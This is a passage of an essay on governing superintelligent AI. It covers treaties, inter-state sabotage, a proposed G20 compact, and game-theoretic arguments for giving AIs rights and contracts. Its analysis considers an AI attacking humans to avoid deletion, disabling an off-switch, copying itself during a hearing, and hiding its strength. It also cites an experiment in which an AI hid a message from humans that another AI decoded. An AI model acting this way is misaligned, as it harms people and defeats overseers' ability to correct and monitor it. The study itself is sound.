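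Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal answers part of this objection, since it includes inspection and force. But inspection gets harder as AI becomes more efficient. If a given ability needs half as many chips each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 100 in ten years. Inspectors can find a large data centre from its buildings and electricity use, but 100 chips would fit in a basement. Restricting research would slow this trend, though ideas are much harder to police than hardware. A treaty might therefore delay superintelligence for years or decades without preventing it for good.

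### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats instead. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to produce a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would endanger them whether the rival kept control of it or not. A state that expects sabotage has little to gain from starting such a project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear missiles because the other would retaliate.

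A state would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make the chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the site, or threaten other targets. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it.

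To keep such a conflict limited, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say in advance how they would respond, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. They also want data centres far from cities, and inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. An AI system could carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, which would protect the owner's secrets.

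Deterrence needs no treaty and little trust, but the threats could provoke the attacks they are meant to prevent. *Welcome New Players*, a chapter by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, warns that a state has reason to strike first if it believes, even wrongly, that a rival will soon be able to take over the world.

The speed of AI research would make such mistakes more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if AI systems took over AI research and made it only ten times faster, they would do a decade's work in a year. If spies needed six months to be certain of what they were seeing, five years' worth of progress would have happened by then. A state that fears being too late will act on weaker evidence. Threatening a government also does nothing to restrain an AI that has already escaped that government's control.

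In practice, the treaty and the threats might depend on each other. Yudkowsky and Soares would back their treaty with force, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections.

### The Manchester Compact

Governments have so far tried much milder measures than either plan. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a point where AI could improve itself without human direction. Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November of that year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. People should be able to notice when an AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should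 check the developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these aims requires anyone to stop or slow down. Pursuing them could make a stricter agreement easier later, because treaty inspectors would need much the same access and skills as the independent experts.

Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that no reliable evidence shows current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act.

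The United States may not agree to much. President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American counterpart of the British institute receives about 10 million dollars a year, roughly an eighth as much. The two governments do cooperate on narrower matters. Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and critical infrastructure that same month, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). For the wider agreement, he wants to copy the G20, which set up small working groups during the 2008 financial crisis to draft principles for each country to put into practice.

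Turobov (2025) reports in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* that an analysis of 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 found no discussion of AI governance in terms of competition, race or rivalry. Turobov takes this as evidence that an arms race is not inevitable. But the G20's AI principles are not binding, and states can sign such texts without giving anything up. At the first AI safety summit in 2023, 28 nations, including the United States and China, agreed to work together on the risks, but binding rules were not among the summit's goals, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. The Manchester Compact would be a stronger sign of cooperation if it included checks that a government or company could fail.

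### Salib and Goldstein's game

If people do not prevent the development of powerful AI, they may have to deal with systems whose goals differ from theirs. Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider how the law could keep the two sides from attacking each other. Under present law an AI is its owner's property. An owner has good reason to delete or retrain an AI that pursues the wrong goals, and the AI therefore has reason to disable people before they can do so. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

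| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing if it doesn't. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 if it doesn't. The AI should attack in either case, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by not attacking. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

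The two sides could not avoid conflict by signing a contract not to fight, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Threatening to punish the AI would not help either, because it already expects people to delete it.

A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only under favourable assumptions. If the right leaves an obedient AI with 1,500 and the humans who exploit it with 3,500, the AI does better than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave them with less than 3,000, so no right of this kind would work. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because everything it gives the AI comes out of their share.

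### How much the future has to matter

Cooperation becomes more attractive if the two sides expect to meet again. Let *T* be what a player gets by betraying a partner who cooperates, *R* what each gets when both cooperate, and *P* what each gets when both fight. The discount factor, δ, is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is lower for players who are impatient or think there may not be a next round.

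Suppose that after one betrayal the two sides fight in every later round. A player who always cooperates receives *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A player who betrays the other receives *T* once and *P* from then on, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if:

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs divided by 1,000, *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1. The discount factor must then be at least 2/4, or 0.5. A stronger side loses less in a fight, so its *P* is higher, and this changes the requirement:

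| What the stronger side gets from fighting (*P*) | Lowest discount factor at which it cooperates | Average number of rounds it must expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| More than 3 | none | none |

The last column applies to a player who discounts the future only because the relationship might end. Once *P* exceeds *R*, even a perfectly patient AI has no reason to cooperate. The weaker side may want peace as much as before, but peace requires both sides to want it.

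*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different game, in which humans either trust an AI or try to shut it down first. If confrontation is at least as good for the AI as peace, conflict is the only stable result, because humans expect betrayal and act first.

### Contracts between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then sell people a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own goals. Each bargain would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. If every trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth slightly more than the 5,000 that either could gain from a surprise attack.

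This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would in general only increase the number of trades required, but that holds only if the discount factor, δ, is high enough. In their game an attack ends all further dealings, so the condition for cooperation is stricter than in the table above. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is 0.9995, about 3,580 trades would be enough. If δ is 0.999, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and the AI should attack.

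With one trade a day, a discount factor of 0.9994 means valuing a gain a year from now at about 80 percent of the same gain today. A patient AI could meet this condition, but not if it saw a one-in-1,000 chance each day that its developers would replace it. A fixed retirement date would be even worse, because on the last day the AI would have only one trade to lose by attacking. People who realised this would want to attack the day before, the AI would want to act before them, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein note that their result requires that nobody knows in advance when the trading will end.

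Trade also does not make peace the only stable result, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and one side thinks the other is equally likely to trade or attack, then trading and attacking are both worth 3,000 to it on average, and any further suspicion makes attacking the better choice. Larger gains from trade make peace less sensitive to fear. If continued trade is worth 14,000, trading is the better choice as long as the chance that the other side will trade is above 10 percent.

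Salib and Goldstein support the argument with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. These results make it plausible that trade discourages violence, but the groups involved had similar abilities and could seriously harm each other.

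The proposal is mainly for AIs of moderate power, which could hurt humanity badly but would risk a great deal by trying. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. Because a moderately powerful AI might use its earnings to become that powerful, they would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on buying weapons or improving itself without human oversight. An AI with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it. They would not give AIs a right to copy themselves or to keep their activities private.

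People could also make victory less valuable to an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest, among other measures, a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. In the simple repeated game, lowering *T* from 5 to 4 reduces the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.33. Such a system would resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose between states. A false alarm could be very expensive.

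Even when both sides prefer peace, the terms may favour the stronger side. Suppose an AI has a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 percent of all resources. It could expect to get about 98 percent of the total by fighting, so it would accept no less in a peace deal, and people could keep at most about 2 percent. That would still be twice what people have now if AI had made the economy 100 times larger, but without any growth they would lose nearly everything even in peace.

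### Voluntary exchange and AI rights

Foresight Institute makes a broader case for trade with AIs. Like Peterson and colleagues' plan for many rival AIs, it relies on voluntary dealings. If an AI can get what it wants only through such dealings, its wish for more resources is no more a problem than a company's wish for more customers. If this worked, it would largely solve the problem of unknown goals. But people would have to prevent theft, force and fraud by AIs that might be much better at all three than humans are.

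Writers who favour rights for AIs disagree about how much to offer. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights, the numbers that make up its neural network, and the computing resources it needs to exist, as securely as people hold the right to their own bodies. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people could give AIs rights and still shut down a dangerous one. Human rights often conflict, and courts have long experience of deciding which should give way. The paper maintains that an emergency shutdown would be at least as safe and practical if AIs had rights as it is when they are property.

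The two proposals conflict. A reliable off-switch lowers what an AI can expect to gain from an attack, but it also lets people attack the AI at any time, which gives the AI a reason to disable the switch. Secure ownership weakens that reason but makes a dangerous AI harder to stop. Requiring a fair hearing before a shutdown might be a workable compromise when there is time for one, but it would be of little use against an AI that could copy itself elsewhere during the hearing.

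### The orangutan objection

These bargains all depend on people having something an AI wants. In an online reply to the Foresight Institute chapter, one critic compared humanity to orangutans. Voluntary exchange has served humans well, but nobody trades with orangutans, even though they can do things that people cannot, and they have lost much of their forest. The critic expected a superintelligence to find humans equally useless, just as the best chess engines no longer gain anything from a human partner.

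The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her 500 dollars in lost earnings. An accountant would take a full hour but charge only 300 dollars, so hiring the accountant saves her 200 dollars.

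Similarly, an AI with too few chips might hire people to maintain its servers. Controlling a robot to do this would use chips that the AI would rather devote to its main goal, while hiring people would use few. The more the AI could achieve with each chip, the more it would gain from leaving such work to people.

The argument fails if the AI is short of something that people need to live. Salib and Goldstein say an AI limited by energy would prefer to maintain its own servers, take over the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope a very capable AI would end this shortage, for instance by inventing practical fusion power.

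Comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than having no dealings at all, not that it is better than taking. Suppose an AI gains 10 a year by trading with the people of a region and could gain 50 by covering the region with solar panels. The AI would do better without the inhabitants unless removing them cost it more than 40 a year. Something close to this happened to the orangutans. People took their land because they wanted it for other purposes and the orangutans could not make them give anything in return, not because orangutan labour was worth less than nothing.

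Unlike orangutans, humans can negotiate, own property and go to court, so institutions might protect them from more capable AIs. Retired people keep their savings although they no longer work, because the rules that protect them also protect everyone else. In a world of many AIs, each might uphold property rights because it fears the others. *Against Coercion* likewise expects AIs to value its proposed contract as protection against one another as well as against humans.

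This is a better reply than comparative advantage, because it does not require people to be productive. But the powerful can protect one another's property and still take that of a group they can easily tell apart. The Portuguese Inquisition, for example, kept seizing the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent even though the seizures damaged trade and made foreign merchants reluctant to deal with Portugal. Salib and Goldstein use this case to explain why AIs would need legal protection from humans, but it applies equally well to humans who need protection from AIs.

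Another reply is to make commitments early. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant AIs rights before AIs are dangerous, when people could still take everything the AIs produce. Because people would be giving up something they could have kept, granting rights then would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise made under threat. It might also establish courts, contracts and habits of trade that later AIs would find convenient to keep. This could prevent a war that began only because each side feared the other. It gives much less protection against an AI that does not fear humans but wants to use their land for something else.

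The critic also objected that, even if AIs want to trade, people often agree to things that are bad for them, and a superintelligence could offer bargains whose drawbacks they would not see. To protect people from such bargains, a court or an adviser would have to know what was good for them, which is much of the problem that voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid. Consumer law deals with milder cases through cooling-off periods and bans on certain terms. Such rules would probably help against known tricks, but less against new ones.

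### Checking an AI's promise

People who make a deal with a superintelligence cannot foresee its strategy, but sometimes they do not need to because they can check what it delivers. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm a theorem before people carry out their side of the deal, and doctors can test a vaccine, although a trial may miss effects that nobody thought to look for. A promise not to do something, such as make secret copies of itself, is much harder to check because the AI delivers nothing that people can test.

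A good record is also weaker evidence than it would be with a human partner. Suppose one AI will always keep its word and another will break it as soon as it would gain more by fighting. Both behave the same way until then, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would still have to think so after a thousand kept promises.

Inspecting an AI agent's code could reveal things that its behaviour does not. Foresight Institute describes software agents that read each other's code before making agreements. Alice's agent might promise to send her part of a project as soon as Bob's part arrives, and Bob could examine the program to confirm that it will. Research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggests that agents that can prove things about each other's code might cooperate in situations where other agents would not.

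This works for a short program with clear instructions. Leading AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as a plan. Even complete access to a program, as with Stockfish, does not give people a quick way to find out what it will do. AIs might learn to inspect one another before people can inspect them, and could then make binding agreements that left people out. The Foresight chapter acknowledges this danger. It also describes an experiment in which an AI that was forbidden to reveal bad news about Microsoft wrote about clouds on the horizon instead. Human readers missed the message, but another AI understood it.

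The AI would have trouble trusting people too. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that present AI development does not meet the conditions for stable cooperation. Even developers cannot see what their systems are aiming for, and the systems have no reason to believe that people care about their welfare and no remedy if people break an agreement. Developers also test models in invented situations, so a model may reasonably suspect that a generous offer is another test. If courts regularly enforced contracts with AIs, later models would have some public evidence that such offers were real, though a legislature could still change the law.

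Because an AI's promises would be hard to check, people would have to rely mainly on its incentives. They would need to estimate what it could gain by fighting, which is easier than predicting how it would fight. That gain depends partly on things people can observe, such as which machines the AI can access and whether it still needs factories that people run. But people could underestimate the AI. In chess, grandmasters' early success against engines that started without a knight was a poor guide to what an engine could do after training. An AI that expected people to cancel a deal once it looked too strong would also have reason to hide its strength. One precaution is to divide what the AI is promised into instalments and test the AI again before handing over each one. If it broke its promise, people would then lose one instalment, unless it had already received enough to win a fight.
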